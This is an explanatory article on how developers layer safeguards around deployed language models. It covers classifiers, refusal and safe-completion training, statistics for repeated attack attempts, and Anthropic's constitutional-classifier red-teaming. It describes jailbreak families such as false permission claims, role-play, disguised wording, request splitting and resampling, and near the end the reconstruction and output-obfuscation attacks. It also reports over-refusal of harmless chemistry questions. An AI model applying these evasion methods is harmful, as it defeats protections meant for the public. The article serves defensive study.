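# Red-teaming and layered safety filters for deployed language models

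## What layered safeguards are and what they defend against

A large language model writes text in reply to text. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, run these models on computers they control and let the public use them through an app or a programming interface. The models have learned from enormous amounts of writing, including a good deal about chemistry, biology and computer security, and some of what they can explain would help a person do serious harm. So the companies train them to refuse requests for such help.

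Training alone does not stop a user who works at getting around it. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its protections, and developers add further measures in case one succeeds. A safeguard is any measure that keeps a deployed model from giving harmful help, and each separate safeguard is a layer. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes layering as the usual practice among the forum's members, which are leading AI developers. Security engineers call this defence in depth, because an attacker who gets past one barrier meets another. OpenAI's practical reason for layering in cybersecurity is that the subject touches almost every field, so neither restricting knowledge nor vetting users would be enough alone.

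### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks a hosted model, one that runs on its developer's servers, how to grow a particular dangerous bacterium. The user could be a student revising for an exam, a vaccine researcher, or someone who means harm, and all three might word the question the same way.

The developer knows something about the account before the user asks a question. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes defences that block fraudulent sign-ups. OpenAI's newer models refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that the company rates as higher risk, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), its post on preparing for the GPT-6 Astra model. Developers can also use account checks to loosen the rules for some users. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of verified medical researchers who need a model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens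 to develop vaccines.

The next layer is the input filter, usually a classifier, which is a smaller model that scores text as harmful or harmless. Anthropic runs several at once, each of which detects a different kind of harm. When a score is high, Anthropic can add instructions the user doesn't see to steer Claude's answer, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the answer entirely. In a statement quoted by SC Media, OpenAI lists its possible responses as blocking the output, sending the prompt to "safer or less capable models" and escalating the case for enforcement.

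If the question gets through, the model itself may answer fully, answer partly or refuse. An output filter scores the text as the model writes it and, if it is fast enough to keep up, can cut the answer off partway. Disguising the prompt works less well against this filter than against the first, because a useful answer usually still has to contain the dangerous content in readable form. Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) without much extra computing or many mistaken interventions.

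The last layer is review after the conversation is over. Some misuse shows up only across many exchanges, so Anthropic summarises each interaction and analyses the summaries for each account. It also looks for unusual spikes in activity and monitors forums where attackers talk. Human reviewers can handle ambiguous cases, though slowly. The developer may then warn the user, close the account or, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, report severe cases to the police. Review cannot undo an answer the user has already read, but it can stop the next one and show the developer what the faster filters miss. It also somewhat reduces the privacy of everyone whose conversations stay in the logs.

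### Who the attackers are, and why biology, chemistry and cyber

Safeguards cover many kinds of misuse, including spam, fraud and child abuse material. The most demanding ones protect against biological, chemical and cyber attacks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that the three threats the policies most often cover are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. The last is mostly a different problem from a user's harmful request.

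Severity explains much of this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risk, has a threshold for novel weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. OpenAI argues that when the stakes are this high, a developer should decide how strong its safeguards need to be before an attack happens. Anthropic also considers scarce human expertise to be currently the main barrier to developing such weapons, and a language model can supply that expertise. In cyber misuse, a model can do the work as well as explain it. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as able to find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

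How strong a layer has to be depends on who is attacking it, and the companies' policies sort attackers roughly by skill and money. The lowest tier is novices. Anthropic's example is someone with an undergraduate science or engineering degree, and OpenAI's definition is similar. Skilled attackers are the next tier. For novel weapons, Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and help from people with recent doctorates. States are the top tier. METR's comparison shows that G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, reserves its highest level of protection for models that must withstand jailbreak attempts backed by state programmes. OpenAI has already banned accounts that it tied to state-sponsored hackers.

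Novices have the most to gain from a model and are the easiest to stop. A skilled team needs less help, but it can build its own jailbreaks, open many accounts and keep trying for weeks. Novices become harder to stop once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, because they can then copy what took an expert a month to find.

### Why a trained refusal is inconsistent

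Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples of such requests paired with refusals, then rewarding the answers that human or AI graders prefer. The model learns to refuse requests that resemble the ones in training, rather than checking each request against a list of forbidden subjects. The Frontier Model Forum points out that such training changes surface behaviour and leaves the underlying capability in place. Whether the model withholds harmful knowledge therefore depends on whether it has learned to see the request as harmful.

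That sense is dependable for ordinary phrasings, but less so for requests that are worded unusually, written in a language that was rare in the safety training, or made at the end of a very long conversation. These may fall outside what the model learned. Models also normally pick each word with some randomness, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. Developers could train the model to refuse anything faintly suspicious, but it would then start refusing legitimate medical questions.

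Recent models are much better at resisting jailbreaks than their predecessors. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still failed to refuse about one in twelve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, explains that its jailbreak tests of this kind attack the model without its production classifiers, so they measure only one layer of the safeguards.

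Most known jailbreaks belong to a few families, each of which exploits a particular weakness:

- In a false claim of permission, the user pretends to hold a job or an authorisation that would make the request acceptable, which the model usually has no means of checking.
- In role-play, the user wraps the request in a story or a character so that the harmful content looks like fiction.
- With disguised wording, the user encodes, translates or misspells the request so that the model or the filter fails to recognise it.
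- A user can split a request into harmless-looking pieces and put the answers together afterwards.
- Over a very long conversation, the user moves towards the harmful subject gradually, or buries it under other material.
- In automated search, a program (often another language model) writes and tests large numbers of prompts and keeps the ones that work.

Attackers freely combine these techniques. Splitting a harmful request across messages is especially hard for filters to catch, because each message may look harmless on its own, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that an attacker can spread the pieces over several accounts. This is one reason OpenAI has widened the range of activity it monitors for high-risk users.

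### The basic measurements

Every classifier needs a threshold, the score above which it flags an exchange as harmful. Say a service receives 10,000 requests a day, 10 of them harmful. The classifier gives each request a score between 0 and 1, and the developer sets the threshold at 0.8. The classifier flags 9 of the 10 harmful requests and 50 of the 9,990 harmless ones (false positives).

The filter left 99.5% of harmless requests alone, but 50 of the 59 requests it flagged were harmless, because there are far more harmless requests than harmful ones. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.6, the filter might catch the tenth harmful request but also flag 300 harmless ones. Users notice these errors, and OpenAI warned before releasing GPT-6 Astra that its checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and tasks with no obvious connection to security.

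Developers test the whole system by red-teaming it, which means deliberately attacking it, or permitting others to, to find its failures before anyone else does. If red-teamers make 200 attempts on this imaginary service and get a harmful answer 6 times, the attack success rate is 6/200, or 3%.

A low success rate per attempt can mislead, because a real attacker does not stop after one. If every attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. This figure is only a guide, because real attempts are not independent (an attacker learns from each failure, and some prompts will never work). One of OpenAI's tests accounts for repeated attempts by giving the attacker a budget of *n* attempts and counting the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. Account monitoring also helps defend against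 repeated attempts, because dozens of failed attacks from one account are hard to miss.

### What developers have promised

Many of these safeguards date from 2023 and 2024. During the GPT-4 period, OpenAI ran dedicated moderation models, used its language models to monitor for abuse, and disclosed jointly with Microsoft that state actors had misused its technology. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, recounts that the policy set the protections required at each level of capability and committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put them in place. OpenAI (2025) dates its Preparedness Framework to December 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind.

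Twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models by December 2025, by METR's count, and all twelve policies include safeguards against misuse after release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. For the next level up, "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development. Google DeepMind writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, and releases the model only after an internal body finds the argument adequate. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy commits the company to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first generation, conduct red-teaming, pay outsiders who report jailbreaks, and control which trusted users may bypass the filters.

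These promises concern effort and judgement more than results. OpenAI sets an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but its framework doesn't put a number on "sufficiently", and the company decides when a safeguard meets the threshold. Anthropic expects to keep individuals and small teams from becoming significantly more dangerous, but says it "cannot make guarantees" against attackers who keep adapting.

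Companies also change their promises. Anthropic once committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, because it says it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone. OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Laws now limit how far a company can weaken its commitments. GovAI notes that California, New York and the European Union have all built rules on frameworks like these, and the Californian statute requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

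### The limit to hosted models

Nearly every layer on the request's path depends on the developer running the model. A trained model is a file of numbers, called its weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model on other machines without account checks, filters or logs. METR says that safeguards on deployment therefore work only while the developer holds the weights. Theft of the weights removes these safeguards just as publication does, which is why eleven of the twelve policies also cover the security of the weights.

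A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but users can remove it. The Frontier Model Forum cites research in which a little further training on harmful examples, sometimes only dozens, undid it. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, but a user may be able to restore the missing knowledge through more training or by pasting it into the prompt. A business that builds a service on a downloaded model can add classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard. These protect that service, but a person who runs the same model at home can leave them out.

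## Training a model to refuse, and measuring whether it does so every time

Refusal training is the only safety layer built into the model itself, so it is present whether the developer hosts the model or someone else downloads it. Developers add it in stages, after the model has learned to predict text and before the public can use it. Each stage makes refusals more likely but not certain, so it is useful to measure how often the finished model refuses and under what conditions.

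### From example refusals to a written policy

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Developers pair harmful requests with good refusals and adjust the model's weights until it tends to write similar refusals.

The next step is preference training, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and people choose the best one. In the most common version, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, then adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, lists several variants. One saves human labour by having an AI critique the answers. Another, OpenAI's "rule-based rewards", breaks a policy into clauses so that the model gets feedback on each one separately.

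With plain examples and preferences, the model never sees the policy and has to pick up the rule from cases. For o1 and o3, two of its reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before answering), OpenAI used a method called deliberative alignment, which teaches the policy directly:

1. OpenAI assigns each training prompt to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing. Each category has a written specification of what makes an answer safe or unsafe.
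2. A reasoning model receives the prompt together with the specification and an instruction to consult it. OpenAI records the reasoning and the answer.
3. A judge model that can also read the specification filters out the unsafe answers.
4. The model in training sees only the original prompt, without the specification, and learns to produce the recorded reasoning and answer.
5. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and so makes them more frequent, refines the result.

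The recorded reasoning refers to the policy, which is missing in step 4, so the model has to learn the policy's content to reproduce that reasoning. In principle, this helps with requests that no training example covered.

### Safe completions

OpenAI trained its models up to o3 to either answer a request in full or refuse it. Yuan and colleagues illustrate a weakness of this approach with two prompts that asked o3 for the same technical details about a hazardous material. o3 fully answered the prompt written in neutral engineering language but refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. The approach works worst for dual-use questions, whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses, because the wording often doesn't reveal the user's purpose.

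When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it switched to a training method it calls safe completions, which mainly judges whether the model's answer would make a harmful act materially easier. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal with a short reason and some safer alternatives. For example, it can answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. If the user states a clear intent to do harm, the model should refuse even the overview.

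The reinforcement stage gives each answer a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

reward = *h* × *s*

Suppose a model is asked a dual-use virology question, and its reward is a helpfulness score (*h*) multiplied by a safety score (*s*). With invented scores, a complete protocol is very helpful but a severe violation, so it might get 1.0 × 0 = 0. A bare refusal is safe but nearly useless, so it might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A general explanation that points to proper training and supervision might get 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and the model learns to prefer it. A refusal that gives a clear reason can also score well, because helpfulness includes indirect help. But an answer with *h* = 1.0 and a mild violation at *s* = 0.7 would get 0.7 and beat the safe explanation, so which answer the model learns to prefer depends heavily on how harshly the safety grader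 scores borderline detail.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each. They trained two models that differed only in the kind of safety training. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on harmless and openly malicious ones, though it was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit activity. GPT-5 was also safer than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but those two models differ in many ways besides safety training.

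When the newer models did give unsafe answers, those answers tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, a grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

OpenAI wrote the policy, trained the models and chose the automatic grader, so the human check matters. Outside reviewers who hadn't seen the policy compared the two models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. This is good evidence that safe-completion training improves answers without reducing safety, but weaker evidence that it makes them much safer. The prompts also came from ordinary use, where few people try hard to break the model.

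### What the newest rules and system cards describe

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a document called the Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026 around five values, including minimising harm. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't address. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most of the rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, and that firm limits apply only where people need protection.

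The change matters less for dangerous requests than the new structure might suggest. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found that the red lines are unchanged and the order of authority is essentially the same, with no developer or user able to override the top-level rules. But he objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases.

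The previous version is therefore still a fair guide to what a model should refuse. In it, OpenAI (2025) prohibited detailed, actionable steps for making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with no exception for historical or educational questions. For information with both good and bad uses, the model was to give neutral facts without step-by-step instructions or calculations. It could translate or summarise restricted text the user had pasted in, but could not fill in missing parts or correct dangerous details.

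OpenAI's system cards now use "safe completions" as the standard heading. The card for GPT-6 Astra uses it for tests with challenging prompts, with users under 18 and with agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools), and covers jailbreaks separately. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the GPT-6.1 Terra model, keeps the same headings. The November card for GPT-6.2 puts safety training and jailbreak robustness under the safeguards against catastrophic risks, according to the contents of Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

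*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that replaces bare refusals with safe answers that explain themselves and offer alternatives, though its own method keeps the refusal and changes what it contains. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, recounts that Anthropic trains Claude using a "constitution" of behavioural principles. The study found significant gaps between developers' rules and their models' behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges such gaps in its own models and, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), is exploring new training methods to close them.

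### What consistency means

A model refuses consistently if it makes the same decision whenever the difference between two requests shouldn't matter. Several kinds of difference can upset it:

- **Repeated samples.** The user sends exactly the same prompt again.
- **Paraphrases.** The user asks for the same information in other words, as in the two prompts that o3 treated so differently.
- **Languages.** Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro…*, gave GPT-5.2 a safety score of 91.6% on standard tests and 77.5% across 18 languages. The multilingual test had its own set-up and its own instructions for the judge, so language may not explain the whole drop.
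- **Long conversations.** A model may refuse a request in the first message and grant it in the fortieth. OpenAI tests multi-turn jailbreaks separately from single prompts for this reason.
- **System prompts.** These are instructions that an app's developer places before the conversation. Some variation here is deliberate, because developers may change the defaults, but the firm limits should hold under all of them.
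- **Model versions.** An update can undo behaviour that an earlier version had learned, so developers need to repeat the tests for each release.

A model that complies with every harmful request is perfectly consistent but unsafe. Testers therefore need to know both how often a model refuses such requests and how much its decisions vary.

### Asking the same thing twenty times

Most refusal tests send each prompt once. To measure how much single attempts miss, Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts 20 times each to four small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The prompts were plain requests, without any jailbreak, from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench.

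The 20 tries combined each of four temperatures with each of five random seeds. Temperature controls how likely a model is to pick a word other than the most probable one. At 0 it always picks the most probable word, and at 1.0 it picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities. A seed is the starting number for the random choices. A judge model labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

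Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got more than one label over the 20 tries. At temperature 0, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label across the five seeds, compared with 13% to 24% at temperature 1.0. Full compliance was nevertheless least common at 1.0, perhaps because very random answers are less coherent.

These figures need qualifying before anyone applies them to dangerous requests, because many of the changes were between a refusal and a partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of prompts that changed fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The subject of the request mattered even more, and models are least consistent where it is unclear what counts as harmful. Fewer than 16 of the 20 answers agreed for 89% of the copyright requests, while none of the 15 self-harm requests varied that much.

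The least variable model, Gemma, also refused least often, at 78.5%. Qwen 3 refused 92.5% of the time and was among the most variable.

An attacker can use a prompt that works only occasionally. Larsen found 454 combinations of prompt and model, about 13% of the total, with at least one fully compliant answer in 20. Half of these would need about two tries or fewer on average to get a compliant answer, so asking again is an effective attack on these models. Larsen cautions that hosted frontier models, which are far larger and have more safety training, may behave differently. The result is better read as a reason to resample them too than as an estimate of their failure rate.

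### How failures add up

The earlier sum for 50 attempts works for any number of tries, as long as the outcome of one doesn't affect the chances of another. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, then *k* tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Chance that one try succeeds | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
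| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If a model refuses 99.9% of the time, a user who tries once has a 0.1% chance of getting through, but an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance. To reduce that attacker's chance to 1%, the developer would need a failure rate of about one in 100,000, which refusal training alone is unlikely to achieve.

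The tester has the reverse problem. A clean test, with no failures in *n* samples, doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, a clean test happens with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to e^(−*pn*), so *pn* is about −ln 0.05, or 2.996, and the limit is roughly 3/*n*. A hundred samples without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%, and a thousand show only that it is probably below 0.3%. One failure in the thousand raises the limit to about 0.47%.

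Even if a model refuses in all of 1,000 samples, its failure rate could still be 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 samples without a failure. Larsen's 20 tries per prompt are more than usual, but they can't rule out a 14% failure rate on a prompt that the model refused every time.

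### When the tries are not independent

Both formulas can mislead badly when the tries aren't independent. At temperature 0, Llama gave the same text for all five seeds on 73% of Larsen's prompts. Repeating such a prompt a thousand times gains an attacker almost nothing and gives a tester in effect only one sample. Qwen 2.5 gave identical text on only 18% of prompts, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Testers therefore have to check how much the answers vary.

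Failure rates also differ between prompts. If a model always answers one of 1,000 prompts and never answers the rest, its average failure rate is 0.1%. An attacker who repeats a single prompt will succeed on the first try or never, but one who tries all 1,000 is certain to succeed. GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on cyber jailbreaks could mean that about one request in twelve always works, or that every request works occasionally. A tester has to sample each prompt repeatedly to distinguish these cases.

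A hundred prompts sampled ten times each give 1,000 answers but cover only 100 prompts. If the model's behaviour depends mostly on the prompt, the upper limit on the failure rate for new prompts is closer to 3/100 than to 3/1,000. The 3/*n* limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test, and attackers deliberately look for prompts that are different.

### Grading the answers

All these rates depend on a person or program judging whether each answer was harmful. The simplest method is keyword matching, which searches for phrases such as "I can't help". It counts an answer as a refusal even if the model apologises and then gives the instructions anyway. It also counts a safe general answer as a failure if the model doesn't apologise, so it is particularly unsuitable for judging safe completions.

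A judge model reads the whole answer and assigns a label. Developers can give it a rubric, a set of written criteria with a score for each, and have it grade separate qualities. Yuan and colleagues graded safety against OpenAI's policy, helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4, and the severity of unsafe answers on a four-level scale. Expert red-teamers also use rubrics, usually with criteria specific to one field.

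Judge models disagree more than their raw agreement rate suggests. Larsen used two, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, to label the same 35,005 answers, and they agreed on 89.1%. But most answers were refusals, so two judges labeling at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 71% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Switching the judge from Llama to Claude raised the measured rate of full compliance from 5.6% (1,955 answers) to 8.3% (2,915 answers).

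A judge can also label the same answer inconsistently. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 prompts, and for 9 of those prompts the Claude judge gave the identical answers different labels. Some of the variation in Larsen's results therefore came from the judge. When Larsen kept only the answers on which both judges agreed, the share of prompts that changed label fell from 26.8% to 17.5%, so a good deal of the variation was real.

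Grader errors distort the measured failure rate most when failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful. A judge that catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless answers reports about 109 failures, or 1.1%, which is eleven times the true rate. People can reread those 109 answers and remove the false alarms, but they won't find the harmful answers the judge missed. When a test finds no failures, using a judge that catches only 70% of harmful answers raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.3/*n*.

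### What has replaced the older refusal tests

XSTest, SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT, three public tests from 2023 and 2024, established much of this practice. XSTest checked whether models refused harmless questions that merely sounded dangerous. SORRY-Bench covered several dozen kinds of harm, and StrongREJECT graded how specific and convincing a jailbroken answer was. All three use fixed, published lists of prompts, which developers can train on, deliberately or not. A high score on plain requests also predicts little about how a model handles attacks. In tests by Ma and colleagues, established jailbreaks lowered GPT-5.2's score from 91.6% on the standard tests to 54.3%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 88.1% to 41.2%.

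No single test has replaced the earlier tests. Ma and colleagues combine standard prompts, jailbreaks, several languages and regulatory rules, and report a separate score for each. OpenAI has used prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, and its system cards add multi-turn attacks and tasks for agents. Such private collections are closer to what users ask and harder to train on by accident, but outsiders can't rerun the tests, and independent researchers such as Larsen still depend on public lists like AdvBench and HarmBench.

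## Classifiers that read prompts and answers

Models trained to refuse harmful requests still sometimes comply, and a persistent attacker can exploit this. Developers can collect successful jailbreaks and train the model to refuse those too. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic tried this, but the refusals didn't reliably generalize, for instance from ordinary text to code. Anthropic instead used input and output classifiers, which developers can retrain without changing the protected model and can aim at one narrow subject.

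### Writing the rules and the examples

Anthropic starts with a set of rules in plain English that list which categories of content the classifier should block and which it should allow. It calls these rules a constitution, but they are separate from the constitution it uses to train Claude. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the blog post that accompanied the paper, gives the example of rules that allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The example rules in the paper are for a classifier that blocks only chemical weapons content. They allow content about school chemistry, cooking and common medicines. They also allow content about crimes such as counterfeiting, because this classifier has to ignore harms unrelated to chemical weapons.

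A language model then writes the training examples. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" model, one without refusal training, because an ordinary Claude would refuse to write the harmful examples. This model writes prompts in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them, and a second model discards any refusals. Anthropic can add a category to the rules and generate the data for it, whereas people writing and labeling examples by hand would have to start again whenever the rules changed.

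Anthropic varies the training examples so that the classifier learns to catch more than plainly worded requests. It translates the examples, paraphrases them, changes the system prompt, rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combines several of these changes. Each example keeps its label, since a forbidden question is still forbidden in another language. Sharma and colleagues found that more kinds of variation generally made the classifiers harder to beat. For the first prototype, they also had a model invent new attacks. They dropped this from the later version because the supposedly harmless examples that came with the attacks were too similar to the forbidden categories and confused the training.

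### Training the classifiers and setting the threshold

The classifiers are language models. Anthropic first used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to reduce computation, and trained one copy to judge prompts and another to judge answers. It used the version of Haiku from before any assistant training, because a finished assistant may already have learned to treat every discussion of explosives as harmful, which makes a narrower rule harder to learn. The input classifier also learns to block attempts to agree on a code with the model, whatever the subject, because a coded answer could get past the output classifier.

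The training data includes ordinary harmless prompts from contractors, but these could not replace examples generated from the rules about allowed content. Adding the generated examples improved robustness by more than 40%. Harmless examples help to catch attacks because they allow a lower blocking threshold. A classifier trained on too little harmless chemistry gives it high scores, so the developer has to raise the threshold to avoid blocking chemists, which lets more attacks through.

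The last step is to choose the thresholds. Sharma and colleagues tested many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound risky. They rejected any pair that blocked too much, such as more than 5% of single WildChat questions or more than an extra 0.5% of longer WildChat conversations. Of the remaining pairs, they chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks.

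### What the first system stopped

About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking Anthropic's prototype before the company had a version it could deploy. None found a single technique that got the model to answer all ten target questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for use in a product.

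Anthropic instead tested the improved version on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone gave a harmful answer to 86% of them, and adding the classifiers reduced this to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which Anthropic notes was not a statistically significant increase. Sharma and colleagues estimated from Anthropic's prices for each model that the classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of computing. Inputs averaged about 19,000 tokens and answers about 600, so nearly all of the extra cost came from reading prompts.

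The 86% depends on which attacks are tested. Anthropic had kept only prompts that drew a harmful answer from a model without refusal training. On a sample of the prompts that human red-teamers had written for the prototype, that model gave a harmful answer only about 16% of the time, probably because people had changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the filters. Refusal training reduced that to 14%, the prototype's input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%, so in this test too, most of the reduction came from the classifiers.

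Chemists have harmless questions blocked more often than the average user does. On real chemistry questions from WildChat, Claude refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. On the chemistry part of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the classifiers blocked 26%. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the small ones lacked the chemistry knowledge to identify what was dangerous.

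In February 2025 Anthropic put a version of Claude guarded by classifiers online for a week and invited the public to jailbreak it. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons, and 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats over about 3,700 hours. Four participants passed all eight levels, all in the last two days, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

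The public challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when in normal service it could have fixed them. But a real attacker has more than a week. It would have been hard to predict from the 4.4% success rate on machine-generated attacks that somebody would get through every level in six or seven days.

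### Judging an unfinished answer

Chat services stream answers, showing the text while the model is still writing it. Anthropic's output classifier therefore gives a new score after each token, and the service cuts the answer off as soon as a score passes the threshold. Holding the text back until a filter had read all of it would make users wait for every reply.

Each training answer has one label, *y*, which is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. After token *t*, the classifier gives a score *p*ₜ, its estimate of the probability that the complete answer will turn out harmful. Training reduces this total:

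loss = Σₜ BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ) + *λ* × *L*

BCE stands for binary cross-entropy. For a harmful answer it equals −ln *p*ₜ, so a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1 and a score of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.3. For a harmless answer it equals −ln(1 − *p*ₜ). *L* is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly. It keeps the classifier close to an ordinary language model, and *λ* sets the weight of this penalty.

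A harmful answer and a harmless one can open with the same paragraph. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that this kind of training then pushes the score for the shared opening towards 0.5, even though the opening is harmless.

The formula also doesn't account for the fact that once one score passes the threshold, the answer is cut off and lower scores later make no difference. Sharma and colleagues therefore gradually replaced each score with the highest score so far, completing the change by the end of training. If they had done this from the start, the classifier would have learned from only one token in each answer, and training could have become unstable.

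The user can still read whatever appears before the cut-off. To measure this leak, researchers took answers to 10,000 jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. If the output classifier had blocked an answer, they cut it at the token that triggered the classifier and had a language model judge the shortened version. The model found harmful content in 117 of these, or 1.17% of all attempts. The system never blocked another 3.3%, so at most about 4.5% of attempts got something harmful through. But the model judged each answer separately, so this figure doesn't account for an attacker who collects the openings of many answers.

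A bug elsewhere in the service can let more through than the classifier's own errors do. During the prototype test, one report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. Cunningham and colleagues later found similar bugs and now treat reliable infrastructure as a security requirement.

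Checking every token doesn't have to slow the model much. *ADTGuard* (2026) describes a streaming filter that, on a model with 8 billion parameters, raised the time per token from 18.8 to 21.1 milliseconds and the wait for the first token from 104 to 127 milliseconds.

### How attackers got past two separate filters

Anthropic kept testing the two-classifier design and found two kinds of jailbreak that defeated it. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request through a longer, harmless text and has the model put them back together. No single piece looks harmful, so the input classifier doesn't flag the text. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so well that it looks harmless without the prompt, which the output classifier isn't given. An attacker can combine the two methods to get past both classifiers.

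These attacks also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 questions from the Diamond subset of GPQA, first normally and then through two attacks that combined scattered requests with disguised answers. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Guessing would score 25%, because each question has four options, so the first attack left little of the model's ability intact. A novice would get instructions with many mistakes in them and couldn't tell which parts were wrong.

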